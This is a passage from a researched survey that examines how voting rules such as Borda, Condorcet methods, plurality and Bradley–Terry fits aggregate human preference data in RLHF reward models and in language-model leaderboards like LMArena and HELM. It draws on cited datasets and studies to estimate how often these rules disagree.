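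Neither approach protects a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, even though the information matters far more to the few who need it. With only two options, mentioning the grants or leaving them out, Borda and majority rule give the same result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a third approach, in which a model's responses reflect groups in proportion to their size. The tradeoff is that, except in a limiting case, the method doesn't always follow the majority's ranking, even when that ranking has no cycles.

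Researchers have also compared the rules by their worst cases. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang assumed that annotators value each response between 0 and 1 and choose according to a Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter η for how reliably they pick the response they value more. For each rule, they calculated the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the rule achieves. According to Halpern and colleagues, when η is large this ratio is at least about η for the Borda winner and at most about η/2 for a maximal lottery. No rule can guarantee a lower ratio from one comparison per annotator. This favors Nash learning for limiting the worst case, but it doesn't show which rule does better on typical prompts.

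The standard fit is easiest to justify when annotators are all trying to judge the same thing, such as which of two summaries is more accurate. Disagreement is then mostly error, and a 90% majority should get more weight than a 55% one because it is better evidence. When people disagree because they have different values, that argument no longer applies, and better data may help more than a better rule. One comparison from each annotator isn't enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe recent results showing that two are enough under certain assumptions.

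## How often would another rule change the preferred response?

When annotators compare only two responses and their votes count equally, plurality, Borda, IRV and every Condorcet rule select the majority's choice, so switching between these rules never changes the preferred response. With three or more responses, the rules can disagree, but nobody seems to have published how often they do so with human annotators.

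The choice of voting rule can still matter when annotators compare only two responses at a time, as most do, because a reward model pools comparisons from many prompts. If some annotators compare short answers with medium ones and others compare medium answers with long ones, the model has to rank all three kinds, even though no annotator saw all three together.

### Ratings can overturn a majority

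The reduction to majority choice depends on equal votes. Suppose five annotators rate two responses from 1 to 5:

| Response | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 |

Three of the five prefer A, so every ranked rule picks A. B has the higher average because its two supporters prefer it by three points each, while A's three supporters prefer A by one point each.

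This could happen with HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five annotators score the helpfulness of two responses from 1 to 5. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) train reward models on it in two standard ways. One is the Bradley–Terry fit, which follows the majority on a single pair. The other predicts the scores and minimizes the squared error. The average of a set of scores minimizes that error, so if engineers train on every annotator's score, this method favors B.

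Their figures also give an upper bound on how often averaging can overturn a majority in HelpSteer2. If no annotator's two scores differ by more than one point, averaging picks the response that more annotators prefer. Averaging can therefore overturn a majority only when annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them scores the two responses two or more points apart. At most 24% of the 12,000 pairs meet both conditions. The true rate is probably much lower, because the minority's score differences must also add up to more than the majority's. For example, an annotator who is outvoted two to one must prefer the other response by at least three points.

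### Why there is no direct count

A researcher can recount an annotation task under another rule only if several people ranked the same three or more responses. Most public datasets have only one person's judgment per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists one annotator per prompt for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and for PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. PRISM's annotators score several responses to the same prompt, which gives a ranking, but with only one ranking per prompt, every rule picks that annotator's favorite.

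Four other datasets come closer:

| Dataset | Responses compared | Annotators | Each annotator gives | Needed for a recount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 | A choice and its strength | A third response |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 3–5 | A score for each response | A third response |
| Community Alignment | 4 | At least 10, on 2,582 prompts | A favorite | Second and third choices |
| OpenAssistant | 2 or more | Several | A ranking | The rankings before merging |

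OpenAssistant is the most promising of these. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies and ranked each other's replies (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The project merged conflicting rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a Condorcet rule. Ranked pairs goes through the head-to-head majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. A reward model trained on the merged rankings should therefore learn a Condorcet order instead of a Borda one. Merging the original rankings again under Borda or plurality would directly show how often the rule changes the preferred reply.

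### Asking for a favorite applies plurality

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built, asks annotators to pick the best of four responses. Engineers can turn each choice into three comparisons, in which the favorite beats each of the others. Let f(y) be the number of annotators who choose response y. Then y and z meet f(y) + f(z) times, and y wins f(y) of those, so its share is

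$$p(y,z)=\frac{f(y)}{f(y)+f(z)}.$$

A Bradley–Terry model with r(y) = log f(y) predicts exactly these shares, so the fit ranks responses by their number of first choices, as plurality does. The Borda result from the previous section doesn't apply because it assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, and here nobody compares the responses they didn't choose with each other.

In the compromise profile, C has the fewest first choices but beats both of the others head to head. The standard fit puts C first if annotators judge every pair, but last if they only choose a favorite. The annotators' opinions and the training loss are the same in both cases, so the wording of the task changes the voting rule.

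Even if we know only each annotator's favorite response, we can identify some prompts where certain rules must agree. If more than half of the annotators favor the same response, plurality, IRV and every Condorcet rule elect it. With four responses, Borda must also elect it if more than three-quarters favor it. Counting the prompts that meet each condition would give a minimum rate of agreement.

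Zhang, Milli and colleagues also ran a much larger survey, in which 15,000 people in five countries each chose one of four responses to each of 20 prompts, out of 60 in total. Each prompt got about 5,000 votes, roughly as many as are cast in an average Scottish council ward. Two of the responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. In a contest like this, a compromise can win every head-to-head comparison with few first choices. But the researchers didn't collect second choices, so we can't tell how often that happened.

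The average respondent was close to balanced on the value scales, but this doesn't show that the balanced response usually won, because someone who picks one extreme on half of the prompts and the opposite extreme on the other half also averages out in the middle.

### How often annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2. They count a pair as diverging if annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response has at least one annotator who strongly prefers it.

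They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 means annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out about 2,000 pairs with high disagreement, so anyone using that version would underestimate how much annotators differ.

Much of the disagreement is about taste. In samples of diverging pairs, response length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting contributed in 20% and 32%, and errors in 14% and 24%. These figures overlap because a disagreement can have several causes.

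These figures don't measure how often voting rules disagree. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only two responses per prompt, so every ranked rule gives the same result, however divided the annotators are. If MultiPref's four annotators split two against two, all the rules return a tie.

To compare two ways of pooling votes, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on majority labels and another on every annotator's choice, then tested both on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where annotators largely agreed, the majority-label model gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of being chosen, while the other model gave its own preferred response 67%. The gap was smaller on HelpSteer2, at 75% and 72%. These averages measure the models' confidence, not how often they preferred different responses. Counting those cases would come close to answering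 the question, because majority labels push training toward Copeland and individual choices push it toward Borda.

### Do more responses make cycles inevitable?

Without a measured rate, one might turn to theory. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With n responses and at least three annotators, the chance of at least one cycle is no less than

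$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They conclude that a reward model will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences, because scores can't form a cycle.

A cycle among some of the responses doesn't necessarily affect the winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. But they also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses, n, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability falls in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. With larger panels it falls faster, at a rate approaching 1/n.

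Both results depend on Liu and colleagues' assumption that each annotator draws a ranking independently, either under impartial culture or from a Luce model. In a Luce model, each response has a weight, and the annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to these weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many responses there are.

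Under the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks y above z is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the weights all differ, a majority of the whole population prefers the response with the higher weight in every pair, so the population has no majority cycles and a reward model can represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a fixed number of people about more and more responses of nearly equal quality.

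Suppose one response has twice the weight of another, so that two-thirds of people prefer it. A majority of a random panel of five will still prefer the other response 21% of the time, but a majority of a panel of 101 will do so less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem is therefore good evidence that small panels ranking many responses will produce cycles, but it doesn't show that the population's preferences are cyclic outside the exact ties of impartial culture.

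Real ballots differ greatly from these assumptions when there are many voters. Nearly every public election and German survey has a Condorcet winner. The theorem fits small groups somewhat better, since about a quarter of the CIVS online polls have no Condorcet winner.

Liu and colleagues also estimate that about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings over three responses contain a cycle. This would be the actual frequency only if every mix were equally likely. They didn't measure how often cycles occur among annotators.

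### When the voters are criteria

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on cyclic data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, but they built the cycles themselves. They started from UltraFeedback, in which an AI model rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They then switched criteria between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness and C beat A on helpfulness. Their own model, which can represent cycles, predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models got between 50% and 63% right. Bradley–Terry models give each response a single score, and no set of scores can match more than two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle.

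The experiment shows that the new model can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the researchers put the cycles there. The same is true of the synthetic tests in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also used data built from UltraFeedback. The model in that paper adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so it can represent a response that beats every member of a cycle.

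Cycles are easy to find when the voters are conflicting criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But the search covered every set of three measures and every set of three models, so one cycle per subject could be a tiny share of the combinations searched.

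In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using written principles to choose between a pair of responses. Language models extracted the principles from human preference data and decide which response each one favored. The researchers then either pooled these verdicts by majority vote or gave the list of principles to a language model and asked it to judge the pair. The two methods chose different responses in about 27% of pairs, and in about 22% when the principles were better written.

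The rate can be this high with only two responses because the judge doesn't have to give each principle an equal vote. It can weight accuracy above brevity, or ignore a principle that seems irrelevant. Some of the difference is probably noise, since even the same model gave matching verdicts on individual principles only about 81% of the time. The 27% comes from pooling principles, so it can't be used as a rate among human annotators.

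### The sortition study

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested whether choosing annotators by sortition, a lottery designed to match the makeup of the population, changes how a model behaves. The study compared an untrained base model with four versions trained on different selections or weightings of PRISM's annotators. One version used all the annotators equally, and another used only a panel of 145 chosen to match US demographics. The study might seem to show that the voting rule hardly matters.

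GPT-5.2 then ranked the five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, using principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped write. Sana and colleagues pooled the 15,000 rankings with six methods, including Borda, Copeland and Kemeny. For their largest models, all six methods produced the same order, with the 145-person panel's model first and the base model last.

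Some of this agreement is automatic. The score labeled "Copeland" adds up wins and losses on individual rankings, whereas Copeland's rule counts only which model wins each majority contest. The labeled score is therefore the Borda score on another scale. The panel's model, for example, averages 2.459 Borda points out of a possible 4, so it wins 61.5% of its comparisons, and its "Copeland" score of 13,762 follows from that percentage. The method based on the Mallows model, which treats rankings as noisy copies of one central ranking, also has to match Kemeny because both minimize the same count of disagreements.

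Borda and Kemeny also agree for two smaller sizes of model. But the alternatives here are whole models, and a single AI judge produced the rankings. All four trained models used the same training loss, so the study tests the effect of changing who votes, but not the effect of changing how training combines the votes.

The five rankings of answers to each question form a small profile, so the same data could show how often the preferred answer differs between Borda and a true Copeland count. But the result would reflect how consistently GPT-5.2 ranks the answers, not how much people differ.

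The simulations in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) have a similar limit. They compare Borda, Bradley–Terry and other scoring methods on 100 simulated items, each with a single true value. The methods perform similarly once they have enough comparisons, which is expected because there is only one correct order to find.

### What the election data suggest

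The rest of this section is inference from elections and polls, because there is no direct measurement for annotators. The clearest difference is in the number of voters:

| Data | Voters | Alternatives | Voters per alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American elections, average | 70,794 | 5 | About 14,000 |
| CIVS polls with a Condorcet winner, average | 33 | 9 | About 4 |
| Community Alignment, shared prompts | At least 10 | 4 | At least 2.5 |
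| MultiPref | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | 2 | 1.5–2.5 |

On this measure, annotation looks much more like a small online poll than a public election. Ties should be common. If ten annotators are each equally likely to prefer either of two responses, they will split five to five about 25% of the time.

With so few voters, the choice of annotators can also matter more than the choice of rule. If 55% of people prefer A to B, two separate panels of five will disagree on which is better 48% of the time, and no voting rule can prevent that.

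With three responses and three or four annotators, Borda can give another response the same score as a Condorcet winner, but never a higher one. With five annotators it can, as in an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues where two people rank three colors red-green-blue and three rank them blue-red-green. A majority puts blue first, but Borda elects red by 7 points to 6. With four responses, even three annotators are enough. If two of them rank the responses A-B-C-D and one ranks them B-C-D-A, a majority puts A first, but Borda elects B, again by 7 points to 6.

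The contests are also likely to be close, unlike many elections, because engineers often draw all the responses to a prompt from the same model, and these tend to be similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that in 60–80% of cases where a model wrote four responses in the usual way, none expressed a given set of less typical values, such as an emphasis on tradition. When the responses are this similar, changing the rule may change the winner without changing much of what the user reads. Asking the model for four responses with different values made them more varied, so a change of winner would matter more.

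Pooling many prompts gives the reward model far more votes, which should remove most of the disagreement that comes from chance, but won't remove disagreement that comes from the pattern of preferences. For example, if annotators differ mainly in the answer length they prefer, a medium-length answer may be few people's favorite and most people's second choice. It will then lose under plurality however many annotators there are.

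All this suggests that voting rules disagree more often on sets of three or four responses than in political elections, where plurality and Borda differ 8.6% of the time and IRV misses the Condorcet winner 1.6% of the time. We can only guess how much more often, but measuring it wouldn't require a new kind of study. If Community Alignment's annotators had ranked all four responses on the 2,582 shared prompts instead of choosing one, a disagreement rate of about 10% would have a margin of error of just over one percentage point.

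## How often would another rule change a ranking of language models?

Language model leaderboards come in two kinds. On the first, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On the second, each benchmark task counts as a voter, with the models ranked by their scores on it. Only the first kind pools human preferences, while the second resembles Boehmer and Schaar's city rankings.

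Researchers have recounted only a few leaderboards of either kind under another voting rule, too few to estimate how often the rules disagree. Nearly all of these leaderboards have a Condorcet winner, and most of the changes in rank are below first place.

### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, is the best-known leaderboard based on human votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe how the site combines the votes. It gives each language model a Bradley–Terry score r by maximizing

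$$\sum_t \frac{\log \sigma\big(r(w_t)-r(l_t)\big)}{P_t}.$$

Here $w_t$ is the winner of vote t, $l_t$ is the loser, and $P_t$ is the probability of drawing that pair. As in a reward model, σ turns a difference in scores into a predicted share of the vote. LMArena draws some pairs more often than others to make the scores more certain, and dividing by $P_t$ corrects for the uneven sampling. If one pair comes up twice as often as another, each of its votes counts half as much.

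In the long run, every pair of models has equal weight in LMArena's ranking. A Bradley–Terry fit then ranks alternatives by their Borda totals, as it does for reward models, so LMArena's order should be close to a ranking of models by their average share of the vote against all the others. The site also shows models as tied when the confidence intervals around their scores overlap.

LMArena voters compare two models at a time. Researchers therefore can't recount the votes under plurality or IRV, but they can apply any rule that needs only head-to-head results.

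### Recounting Chatbot Arena

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applied four Condorcet methods to 33,000 conversations that the site released in July 2023, covering 20 models. The methods were Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze and a repeated maximal lottery. The last of these puts every model with a positive probability in the lottery next in the ranking, then repeats the process with the rest.

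GPT-4 beats all 19 other models head to head. The four methods agree on the first six places: GPT-4, Claude v1, Claude Instant, Guanaco 33B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM 13B. According to Lanctot and colleagues, the rankings are mostly consistent with the site's ratings at the time, which used Elo, the chess rating system. Elo is a Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the votes.

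The methods first differ at seventh place. Three of them put PaLM 2 there and Koala 13B tenth, but the repeated lottery puts Koala seventh. Koala loses to PaLM 2 and to both versions of Vicuna, the models in eighth and ninth place. But it ties with WizardLM, and the lottery that selects WizardLM gives Koala a 0.3% probability, which is enough to move it up three places.

Further down the ranking, three models form a cycle, in which GPT4All beats RWKV by 2 votes, RWKV beats ChatGLM by 20, and ChatGLM beats GPT4All by 2. The cycle affects only places 12 to 17, because the models in those places all lose to every model above them and beat every model below. ChatGLM comes 14th under the repeated lottery and 16th or 17th under the other methods.

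The cycle is probably noise. Even with only 25 votes, the margin between two equally popular models would typically vary by about five votes, so a two-vote margin is almost no evidence about which model people prefer. Two contests in this cycle had two-vote margins, and reversing either result would break the cycle.

The models in these data varied widely in ability. On a leaderboard where the top few models are nearly equal in ability, the choice of rule would be more likely to affect first place too.

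### When the top-rated model loses head to head

The recount shows that Condorcet methods mostly agree with each other, but Elo can rank another model above the Condorcet winner. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five votes, two for A-B-C and three for C-A-B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by 3 to 2. But A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and C wins only 6, so Elo rates A higher. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 53 Elo points ahead of C and predicts that A will beat C 58% of the time, but A beats C in only 40% of the votes.

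The reversal depends on B, which A beats 5 to 0 and C beats only 3 to 2. Without B on the leaderboard, C would rank above A. Each near-copy of B added would increase A's lead. Elo and other Borda-like scores can shift this way when a developer adds models similar to existing ones.

Soft Condorcet Optimization keeps a rating for each model but approximates Kemeny's rule. It uses a penalty that levels off, like the one An and colleagues proposed for reward models. Lanctot and colleagues proved that the best ratings within a fixed range always give a Condorcet winner the maximum rating. However, gradient descent, the usual training method, can get stuck on worse ratings.

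They tested the method on 12,680 profiles from PrefLib, grouped by number of alternatives. In each group with up to 500 alternatives, gradient descent put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of the profiles that had one. With more than 500 alternatives, it did so in 56%. For the 865 profiles with ten alternatives or fewer, they also calculated the exact Kemeny ranking. Gradient descent's ranking differed most from it with six alternatives, by an average of 4.3% of pairs, or about two-thirds of one pair out of 15.

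These figures measure how well the new method works, not how often Elo misses the Condorcet winner. The nearest estimate comes from Boehmer and Schaar's collection, where Borda missed the Condorcet winner in 12% of the profiles that had one. But the "voters" there were mostly races, weeks and statistics, so the rate for votes on language models could be quite different.

### Different populations with the same votes

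Some disagreements can't show up in pairwise votes. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations that choose among six models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models A-B-C-D-E-F and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different ranking, but every group puts A, B or C first and F fourth.

The two populations have identical head-to-head results. In both, for example, 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to F. Bradley–Terry, Borda and every Condorcet rule that uses only these results therefore give both populations the same ranking, A-B-C-D-E-F. If people try the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favorite, but 40% of the first population find only the three models they like least.

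Plurality would distinguish the two populations, since F has 40% of the first places in one and none in the other. But a leaderboard can't count first places if each user compares only two models.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose a different standard, local stability. The top k models are locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same excluded model to all k of them. In the first population, the top three fail because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to all three. When k is 1, any model meets the standard, because it would fail only if more than 100% of users preferred another model.

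Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from LMArena's data to test whether the site's ranking meets this standard. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of the top 20 models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user's ranking was a random variation on one of these, with larger categories supplying more users.

When users stayed very close to their category's ranking, the top four and the top five models in the overall Bradley–Terry ranking were unstable. More than a quarter of the users preferred one excluded model to all of the top four. With moderate variation, only the top five were unstable, and with a lot of variation, every group was stable. Two alternative methods, which build the ranking by adding models for users whom earlier choices serve badly, produced stable groups at every size and level of variation.

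The experiment shows that a Bradley–Terry ranking can leave out a large group under plausible conditions. It doesn't show how many real users LMArena leaves out, because the same person may write prompts in several categories and want a different model for each. Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run their methods on the existing votes, since the methods require choosing which models each user compares.

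### When tasks are the voters

A benchmark usually has a score for every model on every task, so researchers can turn each task into a ballot that ranks every model and then apply any voting rule. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), by Mark Rofin and colleagues, is an early example.

In their 2023 paper, Lanctot and colleagues did the same with AgentBench, which tests models on eight tasks such as shopping online and using a database, and with Stanford's HELM benchmark. They analyzed HELM twice, first with eight kinds of measure as the voters, such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and then with 39 separate tests as the voters.

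| Benchmark | Condorcet rules | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| HELM, 8 measures | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-ada-001 and Cohere Command tied |
| HELM, 39 tests | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 |

Voting rules are unlikely to disagree about first place on AgentBench, since GPT-4 has the best score on seven of the eight tasks. Lower in the ranking, ChatGLM2 comes fifth under Borda and seventh under Copeland. Plurality can't rank 23 of the 25 models against each other, because none of them comes first on any task.

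The eight HELM measures conflict more. Six models come first on at least one measure. Text-ada-001 comes first on two, which is enough to tie for the lead under plurality, but it isn't in the top ten under Borda or Copeland.

The disagreement in the last row is probably due more to missing results than to the voting rules. HELM hadn't run every model on every test, and a model gets no Borda points from a test it wasn't run on. Code-davinci-002 beats every other model head to head on the tests they share, but it isn't in Borda's top ten. With complete results, the two rules might have agreed.

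Changing the task weights can affect a ranking more than changing the rule. When Lanctot and colleagues counted toxicity five times, and bias and fairness three times each, the eight measures no longer had a Condorcet winner. YaLM, which isn't in Borda's top ten with equal weights, then came first under seven of nine rules.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Condorcet winner in two larger benchmarks, MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks. The MMLU cycles in *Beyond Arrow* came from conflicting measures. With accuracy as the only measure and each of the 57 subjects counted as one vote, one model beats each of the others.

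HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over all tests. This gives the same order as Borda if there are no ties. In 2025 HELM's Capabilities leaderboard switched to the average score, partly because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, and partly because small differences in scores can change it a lot.

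Gordienko and colleagues studied how this choice affects developers who train on the test data. They calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training produces a perfect score. The table gives the median across models.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
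| Head-to-head majorities | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These results show that the rules reward different kinds of improvement, but they aren't disagreement rates. A few very large gains can raise an average score a lot. To win by head-to-head majorities, a model needs to match or beat each rival on only half of the tasks. Mean win rate also counts how many models it beats on the remaining tasks, so a developer has to improve the model on most of the benchmark.

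### Is it the rule or the noise?

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so a ranking can change even if the rule stays the same. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) measured how rankings change between attempts and between rules. They gave 20 reasoning models four mathematics competitions of 30 questions each, with 80 attempts at every question, and compared 72 ranking methods, including Bradley–Terry, Borda and Copeland.

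They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With all 80 attempts, the average agreement between the ranking by accuracy and the rankings from other methods was 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the competition. Between 19 and 34 methods gave the same order as accuracy. The lowest agreement was 0.68 to 0.79, and the methods that differed most included versions of minimax and of Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes models with low Borda totals.

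With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so a τ of 0.95 means that about five pairs change order, ignoring ties. On HMMT 2025, the hardest competition, replacing accuracy with another method reversed about that many pairs on average. Keeping accuracy but using one attempt per question instead of 80 lowered τ to 0.79, reversing about 20 pairs. With the four competitions combined, changing the method reversed about four pairs on average, and using a single attempt reversed about 13. Noise from using a single attempt therefore reversed three to four times as many pairs as the average change of method.

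Some of the agreement between methods is automatic when answers are marked right or wrong. Suppose model A gets 30 questions right that model B gets wrong, B gets 20 right that A gets wrong, and they both succeed or both fail on the rest. A then beats B by 10 questions, which is also the difference between their total scores. Head-to-head majorities therefore follow the order of accuracy and can't form a cycle. If each right-or-wrong answer counts as a vote, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all produce that order. The methods can disagree more on tasks with graded scores or human judges.

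Kendall's τ also counts a swap between the top two models the same as one between the bottom two, so these averages don't show how often the winner changes.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do separate the top from the rest in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, a study of a financial benchmark. They asked four models to judge how firmly Japanese companies had committed themselves in 253 answers to investors. They used five versions of the instructions, three settings for the randomness of the output and five scoring measures. Each of the 75 combinations produced a ranking of the four models and counted as a "voter".

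Bradley–Terry, Borda and ranked pairs all put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and GPT-5.4 second. Borda and ranked pairs put Gemini 3.1 Pro third and Qwen3 fourth, while Bradley–Terry reversed them. With the main instructions and no randomness, Gemini labeled only three more answers correctly than Qwen3.

Two of the scoring measures were poor at telling the models apart. One gave credit for near misses, so always choosing the most common label would score 91%. The other depended on a category with only two examples. When Chang and colleagues left both out, 45 rankings remained, and all three methods put the models in the same order. Claude was the Condorcet winner, and there were no cycles.

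The one disagreement probably arose because Bradley–Terry and Borda treated ties differently, so it may not be a real conflict between the rules. Every combination compares every pair of models, so the two rules should otherwise give the same order. Models must often have tied on the measure based on two examples, because it can take only three values.

The order can still be uncertain when the rules agree. With the main instructions and no randomness, Claude labeled 61.7% of the answers correctly and GPT-5.4 labeled 56.1% correctly. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Chang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the four models.

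The wording of the instructions had a larger effect than the voting rule. Excluding the two weak measures, rankings that differed only in the instructions disagreed on an average of 47% of model pairs, close to the 50% expected from random orders. Rankings disagreed on 19% of pairs when only the scoring measure changed and 12% when only the randomness setting did. These percentages compare single rankings, whereas the voting rules pooled 45 of them, which removes much of the noise. Since three of the four models were almost level, chance probably accounts for part of the 47%.
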